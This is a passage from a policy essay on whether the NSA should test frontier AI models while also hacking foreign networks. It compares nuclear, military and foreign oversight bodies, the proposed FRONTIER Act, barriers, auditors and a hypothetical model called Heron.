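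This was civilian control but not structural separation, because the commission's own main job was to make nuclear weapons. The American stockpile grew from 13 in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The commission also monitored the dangers of its own work. Between 1951 and 1962 it exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada and assured people living downwind that the fallout would not hurt them. When thousands of sheep died after tests in 1953, it denied that radiation was the cause. A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the government had suppressed evidence of harm. The officials responsible were mostly civilians, so civilian control is not enough if the monitor also does the dangerous work.

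Congress added another conflict of interest in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 revision put the figure as high as 45,000. The commission did not publish the revision and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

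In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing and safety of nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry. Weapons and the development of nuclear power went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Because many of the new regulator's staff had come from the old commission, attitudes changed more slowly than the law. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the staff.

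The new regulator did not take over the regulation of weapons work. The Energy Department went on making nuclear weapons and overseeing safety at its own weapons plants. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had set up an outside safety board for these plants the year before, but the board can only make recommendations. The 1974 reform dealt with the conflict of interest over commercial promotion but left the weapons makers largely to monitor themselves. An AI law could easily repeat this by giving a civilian body oversight of commercial models and leaving the NSA to judge the models it uses for hacking.

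### The NSA's defenders, detached and then merged

In December 2013, the presidential review group that examined the NSA after the Snowden disclosures proposed separating the agency's missions. It recommended making the Information Assurance Directorate, which protected classified and military systems, a separate agency within the Defense Department, and having different people head the NSA and Cyber Command.

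The group argued that hackers who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to close it. It added that senior managers notice a successful break-in more than steady defensive work, the same imbalance as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A separate defensive agency would also find it easier to work with companies and academics.

This would still have been a partial separation. The new agency would have employed the defenders and made their day-to-day decisions, but the defence secretary, who is also in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command, could have overruled it. President Obama adopted neither proposal. Before publishing the group's report, the White House announced that it would keep a single head for the NSA and Cyber Command.

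In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, did the opposite of what the group had recommended and merged the Information Assurance Directorate with the much larger signals intelligence directorate, complaining of "walls of granite" between them. His technical argument was reasonable, since attackers and defenders study the same software and networks, and defenders who know how their colleagues get in can close the same routes. But the merger also left the defenders without their own chief at the top of the agency. Senior intelligence officials told Reuters in 2017 that about 90% of federal spending on cyber programmes went to offence, so the defenders were joining a much better-funded group.

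The agency partly reversed the merger in October 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head, though the directorate still answers to the same director as the hackers. Three months later, the agency told Microsoft about the serious Windows flaw and took public credit. This single disclosure is weak evidence that defenders do better when someone senior gets the credit for their work.

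### One general, two posts

One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement that was supposed to be temporary. It let Cyber Command, then new, borrow the NSA's staff, networks and expertise. Di Pane (2019) sets out the arguments on both sides in *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Defenders of having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command say that person can settle conflicts between the two. Suppose the NSA is secretly reading a foreign general's email and Cyber Command wants to use the same access to shut down the general's network. The attack would probably reveal that access. A single commander can quickly decide which matters more. Separate leaders might each fight harder for their own organisation, and might have to take the dispute to the defence secretary or the National Security Council.

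Critics reply that one person leading both the NSA and Cyber Command may favour one of them, that the two are too big for one person to manage, and that sharing the NSA's hacking tools with the command makes it more likely that someone will discover them. Three retired officers told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2017 to separate the two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One of them was Michael Hayden, a former NSA director. Supporters of keeping a single leader had often used his remarks about how technically similar spying and attacking are.

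Schoka (2019), an army officer at Cyber Command, argued in *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace* for separating the command from the NSA. He complained that it had copied the NSA's caution. A spy agency avoids anything a target might notice, but a military command is often supposed to do visible damage. Cyber Command also depended on the NSA for training, office space and intelligence, which in his view gave the agency an effective veto over the command's attacks.

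Almost everyone in this debate is arguing about how to run offensive operations well, and they rarely mention hospitals with unpatched servers. The conditions that a 2017 law set for ending the double post also concern military effectiveness, such as trained staff and adequate command systems. Cyber Command met one of these conditions in May 2018, when all 133 of its teams became fully operational, but General Rudd still holds both posts.

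After a split, the official who designates covered frontier models would no longer command military cyber attacks. This would be a modest improvement, since the NSA itself breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. If Schoka is right, a split would also remove a restraint on the command, so the government might have a slightly less conflicted monitor but carry out more cyber attacks.

### France, Germany and Britain

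Other countries separate monitors from hackers in different ways. France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI are general cybersecurity agencies, while Britain's AISI tests AI models.

| | ANSSI (France) | BSI (Germany) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | A security secretariat under the prime minister | The interior ministry | The science and technology ministry |
| Who decides on results | The agency's head | The agency's head, under the ministry's supervision | The institute, which cannot block a release |
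| Who else sees evidence | Intelligence services and the armed forces, in a joint crisis centre | Police and intelligence services that ask for help | Developers and other government security bodies |
| First official over both monitor and hackers | Prime minister | Interior minister, for police and domestic intelligence | Prime minister |

France created ANSSI in 2009 and left hacking to its foreign intelligence service and its armed forces. A government review in 2018 contrasted this with the American and British approach, and argued that companies accept the state's help more readily from an agency that doesn't spy. ANSSI still shares what it learns about attacks with the intelligence services and the military, and since 2023 the law has required software makers to report serious flaws in their products to it. France has not published anything like the American equities charter, so outsiders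 can't tell whether such a report reaches the state's hackers. The secretariat that oversees ANSSI also coordinates INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI, with the economy ministry.

The BSI grew out of the code office of Germany's foreign intelligence service and became a civilian agency in 1991. Its independence is disputed because the interior ministry supervises both the BSI and two agencies that want ways into suspects' devices, the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the federal police develop spyware while the agency was publicly distancing itself from such work. The law allows the BSI to help police and intelligence services in some cases but requires it to record their requests.

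The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent and to make every state body report the software flaws it knew about to the agency. It collapsed in 2024 without doing either. Under the present arrangement, one minister with both interests can settle the matter in favour of the police, and the public may never hear about it. That weakens the defence that the minister has to weigh both interests and that voters can hold the minister responsible.

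Britain's cyber-defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Yet when the government began testing advanced AI models in 2023, it put the work in a civilian ministry. GCHQ's director was on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI, and the institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. People interested in offensive uses of AI can therefore advise the institute and probably see some of its results, but they don't employ its testers or decide its conclusions. A government can evidently keep AI testing outside its signals intelligence agency without breaking up that agency.

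AISI has also had the money to hire people who understand hacking. It began with £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. But the government created it without a statute, so ministers can change its task or move it without asking Parliament.

None of the three countries provides clear evidence on whether separation produces better judgements. For example, nobody has compared how quickly ANSSI and the NSA warn the public about the same flaws, and secret sharing would be hard to detect from outside.

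### Proposals for a stronger CAISI

The United States already has a civilian testing body, CAISI, but it is weak. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to consult the Commerce Department, among other bodies, on testing, but the May draft had left Commerce out, according to BGR.

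Several bills would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that would write the centre into law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director. A House Science Committee text (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of becoming law. A later version from the committee (2026) would let the secretary study whether to make the centre a separate agency within the department.

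A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a director who owes the job to the commerce secretary might well obey another White House instruction to stop publishing. To prevent a repeat of June, the law would also have to protect the centre's right to publish and limit the reasons for dismissing its director.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much broader bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would make rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to check the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

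The bill defines a frontier model as one built using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer could work out in advance whether a model was covered, which it can't do with a classified score. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack carried out without human oversight.

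An emergency order would work in stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show all the information behind the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for up to 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it only on a new finding.
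4. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions if necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order.

This is far better than the present arrangement in terms of who sees the evidence. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The NSA could no longer press a developer to hold back a model for that reason. But an official who gave another reason, such as keeping a code-breaking method secret, might argue that the rule did not apply.

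The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the NSA used a model in a lawful hacking operation and the attack spread beyond its targets, as NotPetya did, the bill would not cover the danger. Congress made a similar choice in 1974, when it kept nuclear weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for giving very little detail about the office that would have to do all this. It also points out that officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, which could be a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027,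 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### Who would do the testing

In June OpenAI proposed a strengthened CAISI that would have to evaluate advanced models before their release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little effect. It would also develop its methods together with the companies it was evaluating. Anthropic proposed a stricter system the same month, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

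Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests using government-sponsored research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and experience, and their contracts mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. Under her plan the Defense Department would choose the centres, and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The testers would work outside the military, but the government would still sponsor them. The arrangement would catch technical mistakes but do less about a conflict of interest, since a centre that annoyed the NSA could find its next contract harder to win.

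### Skill, cost and speed

One objection to separation is that few people can judge an advanced hacking model, and many of them work for the NSA. The Atomic Energy Commission solved this problem by taking over the army's laboratories along with their scientists. A civilian AI monitor could not do that without wrecking the NSA, but it would need far fewer people. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a much larger CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, whereas tens of thousands of people work at Fort Meade.

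Lending staff would be the quickest way to fill such a centre, but someone who expects to return to the NSA in two years has reason to keep its managers happy. Permanent transfers would be safer. Where loans are unavoidable, the civilian chief should write the borrowed testers' appraisals, and the NSA shouldn't be able to recall them early. Separation would still erode some of the testers' skill, because people who stop breaking into real networks gradually fall behind those who do. Research on agencies with competing missions also suggests that closely connected tasks can suffer when they are separated.

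The money is easier to find. The same memo estimates that the larger centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The five-year total would be between $490 million and $1.05 billion, compared with $50 million for CAISI at its present budget. Even the highest yearly running cost is about 0.15% of the $106 billion the United States spent on intelligence in fiscal year 2024. The estimates date from 2025, though, and testing today's models may cost more.

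Some of the duplication would be useful. Suppose the NSA and a civilian centre each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but about 11% of the time if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot. A second tester is therefore worth more if it writes its own test tasks.

A separate monitor might also be slower to warn people, because two organisations that disagree about a warning have to take the dispute to somebody above them. This is the same as the referee argument for the double post. But if either the NSA or the monitor could issue a warning, and neither could veto the other's, urgent warnings would go out at least as fast as they do now. The exception is a warning that would reveal how the NSA got its information, which somebody senior would still have to decide on. A civilian route to many of the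 people who need warnings already exists, because the order in the Federal Register gives CISA the job of getting defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### Secrets the civilians would still need

A civilian monitor would still depend on the NSA for intelligence about what foreign hackers are doing. Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using such secrets in model tests do not yet exist in usable form, and she thinks sharing the intelligence may be harder than collecting it. NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG shows the risk when a civilian body has to accept whatever the NSA chooses to tell it.

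Congress could copy the 1946 rule and require the civilian monitor and the NSA to keep each other fully informed. Such a rule is weak because the monitor can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. The rule would work best if some of the monitor's staff could search the NSA's relevant files themselves, but the agency would strongly resist this.

The monitor should depend on the NSA as little as possible for everything else. It would need its own secure computers, because some tests require a copy of the model. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough. They would have to withstand attacks by foreign states, and the memo says no existing data centre is secure enough. Until somebody builds one that is, the civilian testers would have to borrow space from the Energy Department's laboratories or rely on the developers' own machines.

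### Commerce as a monitor

All the bills above would put the monitor in the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. An agency that promotes an industry may withhold bad news about it, as when the Atomic Energy Commission did not publish its accident figures.

The department can also be secretive. After it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the government's requirements for approving models "change constantly and are always a secret".

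Moving the monitor from the NSA to Commerce would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another. The move is probably still worthwhile for cyber tests, because outsiders can catch a lenient verdict on a released model more easily than a flaw that NSA hackers have kept secret. Commerce also has less power to hide its mistakes by classifying them.

A better design would put the monitor outside both departments, as Congress did with nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. That protection also has limits. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is under the Director of National Intelligence, and none of the leaders listed by the Associated Press are from Commerce. Even a monitor outside both departments would have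 to work with a White House that gets much of its advice on AI from the security agencies.

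## Checks on a monitor that keeps both roles

If the NSA continues to evaluate AI models while hacking foreign networks, Congress and the White House can still limit how much it decides alone and unobserved. Other defence and intelligence bodies already work under such limits. The same four questions help to assess these limits: who employs the testers, who decides, who sees the evidence and who can overrule the decision.

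### Advice that everyone can read

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors the Energy Department's weapons plants, has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. They and their staff of roughly 100 have security clearances, and some staff work permanently at the plants.

The board can investigate accidents, hold hearings and summon witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or shut anything down. Its main power is to publish formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. Secretaries have accepted most of them, at least in part. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The laboratory removed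 flammable material and strengthened parts of the building, but arguments about the remaining risk continued for years.

The board's main weakness is that it relies on the department for access. In May 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed which facilities the board could oversee and restricted contractors' dealings with it. The board objected that this broke the law, and in December 2019 Congress guaranteed the board "prompt and unfettered" access. A president can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty. In 2025 it fell below the three members it needs for a quorum.

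A similar board for AI could publish a finding that the NSA had set its threshold too high, or had failed to disclose flaws it knew about in hospital software. It would be too slow to affect the handling of any one model, because the 30-day access period would usually end before the board agreed on a recommendation. It would also need a legal right to the raw test results and access logs from the start, since the NSA can justify secrecy even more easily than the Energy Department can.

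### Testers who don't answer to the buyers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because the armed services were testing weapons they wanted to buy. Its director is a civilian who reports to the defence secretary and not to the officials who buy weapons. The director approves the plan for testing each major weapon under realistic conditions. A weapon can't go into full production until the director has told the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

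However, the director can't stop a purchase. The defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985 after poor results in operational tests, but the army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The office's reports on the F-35 fighter listed hundreds of faults, but the Pentagon kept buying the plane and had nearly 1,000 when it approved full production in 2024.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the cut followed the office's decision to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project. If that decision prompted the cut, the office lost half its staff for doing its job. Even if the cut was only meant to save money, the secretary was able to halve the staff of an office that monitors his own department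 by issuing a memo.

The design would still suit the NSA's AI tests. A test director who reported to the defence secretary and Congress rather than General Rudd could hire people with the right clearances who were not rewarded for hacking. To survive an unfriendly secretary, the office would need a minimum staff or budget set by law.

### The defenders inside GCHQ

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which protects the country's networks, has been part of GCHQ since 2016. In November 2018 GCHQ published its own equities process, which starts from the assumption that telling the software's maker about a flaw is in the national interest. A technical panel considers each flaw first, and an equity board takes the harder cases. The centre's chief executive chairs a committee above them and can pass an exceptionally difficult case to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary.

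The United States spreads these decisions across ten departments, although the NSA runs the process. Britain keeps them almost entirely within GCHQ, where the official who leads its defensive work has a senior role. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, checks how GCHQ applies the rules.

In 2019 the centre told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that attackers could have used much as they used EternalBlue. Microsoft considered the flaw serious enough to issue fixes even for versions of Windows it no longer supported. GCHQ gave up what might have been a valuable tool, so an agency with both missions can choose defence. But GCHQ chooses which disclosures the public hears about, and it doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps. Its review process exempts flaws that a partner has already put through a similar review. A flaw that the NSA decided to keep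 and then shared with GCHQ could therefore escape British review.

GCHQ has also supervised product tests in public. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, paid for a British laboratory where security-cleared Huawei employees searched the company's equipment for flaws. From 2014 an oversight board under a senior GCHQ official published yearly reports, and outside accountants checked that Huawei's headquarters couldn't influence the testers. In 2019 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from the equipment. In its reports, the board criticised Huawei's engineering in some detail without explaining how to exploit the flaws. An unclassified summary of an AI test should do roughly the same. It is easier to be this frank about a Chinese supplier than about an American company whose model the agency wants to use.

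### Why the Navy's reactors are safe

The US Navy's reactor programme largely supervises itself and has an excellent safety record. It has run reactors at sea since 1955, for a total of more than 7,000 reactor-years, without a reactor accident that released harmful radiation. A single office designs the reactors, trains the crews and enforces the safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license these reactors, and the law that created the nuclear safety board excludes them from the board's oversight.

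The programme's record has flaws. When the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, investigators thought flooding had come first, but the reactor had probably also shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating in exams at a training site. Still, the programme is evidence that a military body can oversee its own dangerous technology.

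The American naval reactor programme's safety record probably owes more to its incentives than to military discipline, which didn't prevent several fatal reactor accidents in the Soviet navy. Crews sleep a short walk from the reactor, and foreign ports might turn American ships away after one bad accident. A ship with an unsafe reactor is also a poor warship, so the mission and safety rarely conflict.

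The programme's director holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department and serves for eight years, long enough to deal with the results of early decisions. By contrast, Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 after 14 months in the job. The Brennan Center calls the dismissal part of a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership. Outsiders can also detect some of the Navy's failures. Japan measures radiation in the ports that American nuclear ships visit, and congressional auditors who examined the programme's laboratories and training sites in 1991 found no significant deficiencies.

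AI testing shares these conditions only in part. The NSA suffers if a model disobeys its operators on the agency's own networks, but hospitals suffer if the agency keeps quiet about a flaw in their software, and no instrument can detect that it has done so. The technology is also far less settled. The Navy has spent 70 years refining one basic type of reactor, while an AI test can be out of date within months. The programme's record therefore supports military testing only of models that the military will depend on.

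### Keeping test copies away from hackers

A barrier stops people or information from passing between two parts of an organisation. In an AI test, the testers would have their own accounts and machines, and a log would record each use of the model. Members of hacking units couldn't join the test group, and anyone who left the group might have to wait a year before joining a hacking unit.

Wall Street has tried a similar separation. In 2003 ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that included biased research, after their analysts had praised shares to win them business. The settlement stopped investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay and restricted contact between the two groups. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that analysts whose banks had business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still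 reluctant to criticise it. Testers behind a barrier might likewise stop helping the hackers but still hesitate to report bad news about a model their agency wants.

Barriers can also block too much. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI kept intelligence work apart from criminal investigations. In August 2001, headquarters staff misread the rules on this separation and kept a criminal investigator out of the search for one of the future hijackers. An AI monitor's barrier needs an exception for emergencies, such as a test that reveals an attack already under way, and someone outside the agency should review each use of the exception.

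Limits on use matter more for test copies than for ordinary products. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently send CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards so that testers can measure the models' full ability. A hacker would also find these versions the most convenient to use. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and CAISI's interagency task force includes the NSA, so a barrier would have to cover tests at the civilian centre as well.

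The White House could add such limits without changing its order, because *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) already makes early access subject to appropriate requirements on "use". An agreement could allow the government to use a submitted model only for testing, require it to delete its copies afterwards, and require testers to report any flaws they found to the software's maker. The order creates no enforceable rights, but a developer might be able to enforce a contract. A company that wants defence business might still be unwilling to sue the Pentagon.

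### Joint decisions

If a civilian body and the NSA share a decision, the outcome depends on what happens when they disagree. If each has the earlier miss rate of 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss 4% of dangerous models when either can designate a model alone, but 36% when both must agree. However, if either can designate a model alone, they will also designate more models that are harmless.

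Withholding a finding should require both bodies to agree, so that neither can suppress a warning alone. They also need a deadline for deciding, because otherwise an agency could keep a finding secret by prolonging the disagreement.

Joint decisions fail when one partner can't keep up. CISA is the obvious civilian partner because it already helps build the benchmark. But according to the Brennan Center, the administration has forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. CAISI has more people who can test models, though Executive Order 14409 gives it no vote.

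### Auditors with clearances

An auditor could check whether a barrier had worked, even if the public could not. The NSA's inspector general has the necessary clearances, can demand documents, and reports to Congress as well as the agency's director.

Auditing the log need not take much work. Suppose a hacking unit uses a test copy in 20 separate sessions and the auditor examines a random 10% of all logged sessions. The chance of picking at least one of the unit's sessions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the unit has only two sessions, the chance falls to 19%. Random checks are therefore good at catching regular misuse but poor at catching occasional misuse, and they can't detect sessions that somebody keeps out of the log.

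Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general and formerly the NSA's. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president can't weaken it as easily. However, it can't sue for records of foreign intelligence work as it can for most other federal records. It also depends on lawmakers asking for audits. In 2008 its head told senators that it still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because nobody was requesting work there. Congress could require an audit of the AI tests every year.

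### Summaries and appeals

A public summary could give the number of models the NSA examined and designated, how long it kept them, how many flaws it found and how many it reported. It could also state whether any offensive unit had used a test copy. None of this would help an attacker. But the summaries could become vaguer over time. Since its report for 2021, the Pentagon's test office has also produced a restricted edition with details that the public version leaves out.

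Appeals would help developers who thought a designation was mistaken, but not hospitals that never heard about a flaw. The court that approves intelligence surveillance in the United States has a similar problem, because the targets don't know about the hearings. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue the other side. An appeal panel for AI tests could appoint such lawyers to represent the users of vulnerable software. The panel would need access to the flaws the NSA had kept secret, which the agency would probably resist more than anything else on this list.

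### Two proposals for the order

Mingyan Liu's plan, which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out in full, would put government-funded research centres between the developers and the NSA:

1. The agencies that the order names write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre. The developer gives the centre access directly.
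3. The centre runs the tests on isolated machines and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report which states, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director decides whether to designate the model, using that report.

Liu models the plan on the government's approval process for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk. The plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. It would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the yearly ceiling for the Defense Department's research centres. The centres would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Liu considered CAISI for the role but doubts that it has the money and staff to test enough models within 30 days.

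The main benefit is a written record from outside the NSA. If the director ignored a clear result, an inspector general could find out. But a result of "undetermined" would leave the director as free as before in doubtful cases, where self-interest can most easily affect the decision. One of Liu's four candidate centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does cryptologic research sponsored by the NSA. The memo concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". Its proposal would be stronger if it barred centres that the NSA pays and required the director to send Congress written reasons for departing from a centre's result.

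Liu's second recommendation may do more good for the money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model first, at a one-time cost of about $2.5 million. A partner would have to show what it does for critical infrastructure, protect the model, log its use and provide a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites CISA's earlier partnership with industry as a warning, because it never published clear criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest technology and security companies. Public criteria would make it harder for the NSA to favour its own contractors, and the maker of a hospital records system could see whether it qualified.

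Richards and Arrington (2026) also argue for independent oversight in the Just Security article *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*. They start from the view that advanced AI has changed from commercial software into a strategic national asset. This premise supports an outside check at least as well as it supports more military control. Officials could use it to argue for military control because governments usually guard strategic assets closely, but the more a state values a model as a weapon, the less neutral its own military can be in judging that model.

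### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have private inspectors examine AI developers, but not the NSA. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security.

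The verifier would judge whether the company's safety rules, and its actual conduct, keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines that as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The company would have to give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, and each report would start a 30-day process:

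1. The verifier sends the report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company can't edit it first.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. By day 30, the company files its response with the under secretary and publishes the report, with redactions that it has to justify. Officials who think it has cut too much can ask the under secretary to review the redactions.

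A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But people harmed by such a model could rarely sue the verifier, because the bill makes verifiers immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

The Foundation for American Innovation praises this system for using the industry's specialists instead of fixing technical standards in law. Some companies, however, objected to "aggressive" auditing in the June draft that led to the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing private assessors in OpenAI's rival plan, suggests that with only about five frontier companies, a government assessor could be faster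 and more independent than a new private industry. That objection applies here too, since each company would choose its own verifier.

The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding, and it requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent they are of the AI industry. The U.S. House text doesn't require independence from intelligence agencies, so a defence contractor that builds hacking tools for the NSA might qualify as a verifier. The under secretary could and should exclude such firms when writing the conflict-of-interest rules.

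The bill also does little about how the government uses an early model. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a government test wouldn't trigger the bill's public report on a new model. A company that released a model confidentially for national security reasons could delay publishing that report but would have to send it to the under secretary, so Commerce would at least know about secret customers who were doing more than testing.

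The bill, H.R. 9925, had six sponsors from both parties and was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Thirty days with an invented model

A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates what the checks would change. The NSA takes five days to decide that Heron is a covered frontier model, and the developer then hands it over for 30 days. On day 6, the testers use it to find a flaw in software that 2,000 hospitals use for patient records. A foreign ministry uses the same software.

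Suppose the government decides to keep the flaw secret under the present order. The first outside users get Heron when the 30 days end. They find the flaw on day 40, and the hospitals have a fix on day 70. By then, NSA hackers and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it for 64 days.

With a barrier that includes a duty to report flaws, a joint decision with a civilian body, and a public summary in place, the testers spend two days confirming the flaw and tell the software's maker on day 8. If a fix again takes 30 days, the hospitals get it on day 38 and are exposed for 32 days after the discovery instead of 64.

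| Step | Present order | With the added checks | Extra time | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designating Heron | The NSA's director decides in 5 days | The NSA and a civilian body each test it, and either can designate it | 3 days | Both may rely on tasks the NSA wrote |
| Testing, days 1 to 30 | No published rule keeps hackers away from Heron | Only testers have accounts, and an auditor samples the log | None, if the accounts are ready | One general still commands testers and hackers |
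| Handling the flaw | The government may keep it | The testers report it on day 8 | 2 days of testers' time, within the 30 | A tester could still tip off a hacker in private |
| Choosing the first users | The developer and the government choose, without public criteria | Both bodies apply published criteria | None, if the criteria exist | The NSA's contractors may be the best prepared to apply |
| Telling the public | Nothing required | A two-page summary on day 30 | 3 days of security review, within the 30 | The NSA can press for vague wording |

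Heron comes out three days later, or perhaps a week if the two bodies disagree over the designation. The other drawback is that the NSA loses a way to gather intelligence from the foreign ministry. Someone might reasonably think that loss too great, but under the present arrangement the agency's own side of government can make that choice without the hospitals knowing there was one.

The duty to report provides almost all of the benefit to the hospitals. A barrier alone would keep the hackers from using Heron, but the government could still keep the flaw secret and give it to them later. The joint decision would matter mainly if the NSA had been inclined to leave Heron below the threshold, in which case nobody would have asked for early access.

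In practice the access period may be shorter than 30 days. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the White House has encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. If the first outside users got Heron after 10 days, they would find the flaw on day 20, and the fix would arrive on day 50 even under the present order. The hospitals would then be exposed for 44 days, so the duty to report would spare them 12 days of exposure instead of 32. But the testers would have only four days after finding the flaw to look for others.

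The designs differ most in who can overrule the person who decides:

| Design | Who employs the testers or inspectors | Who decides | Who sees the evidence | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | The board, outside the Energy Department | The energy secretary, after the board's advice | Cleared board staff; the public sees recommendations | The president; the board has no veto |
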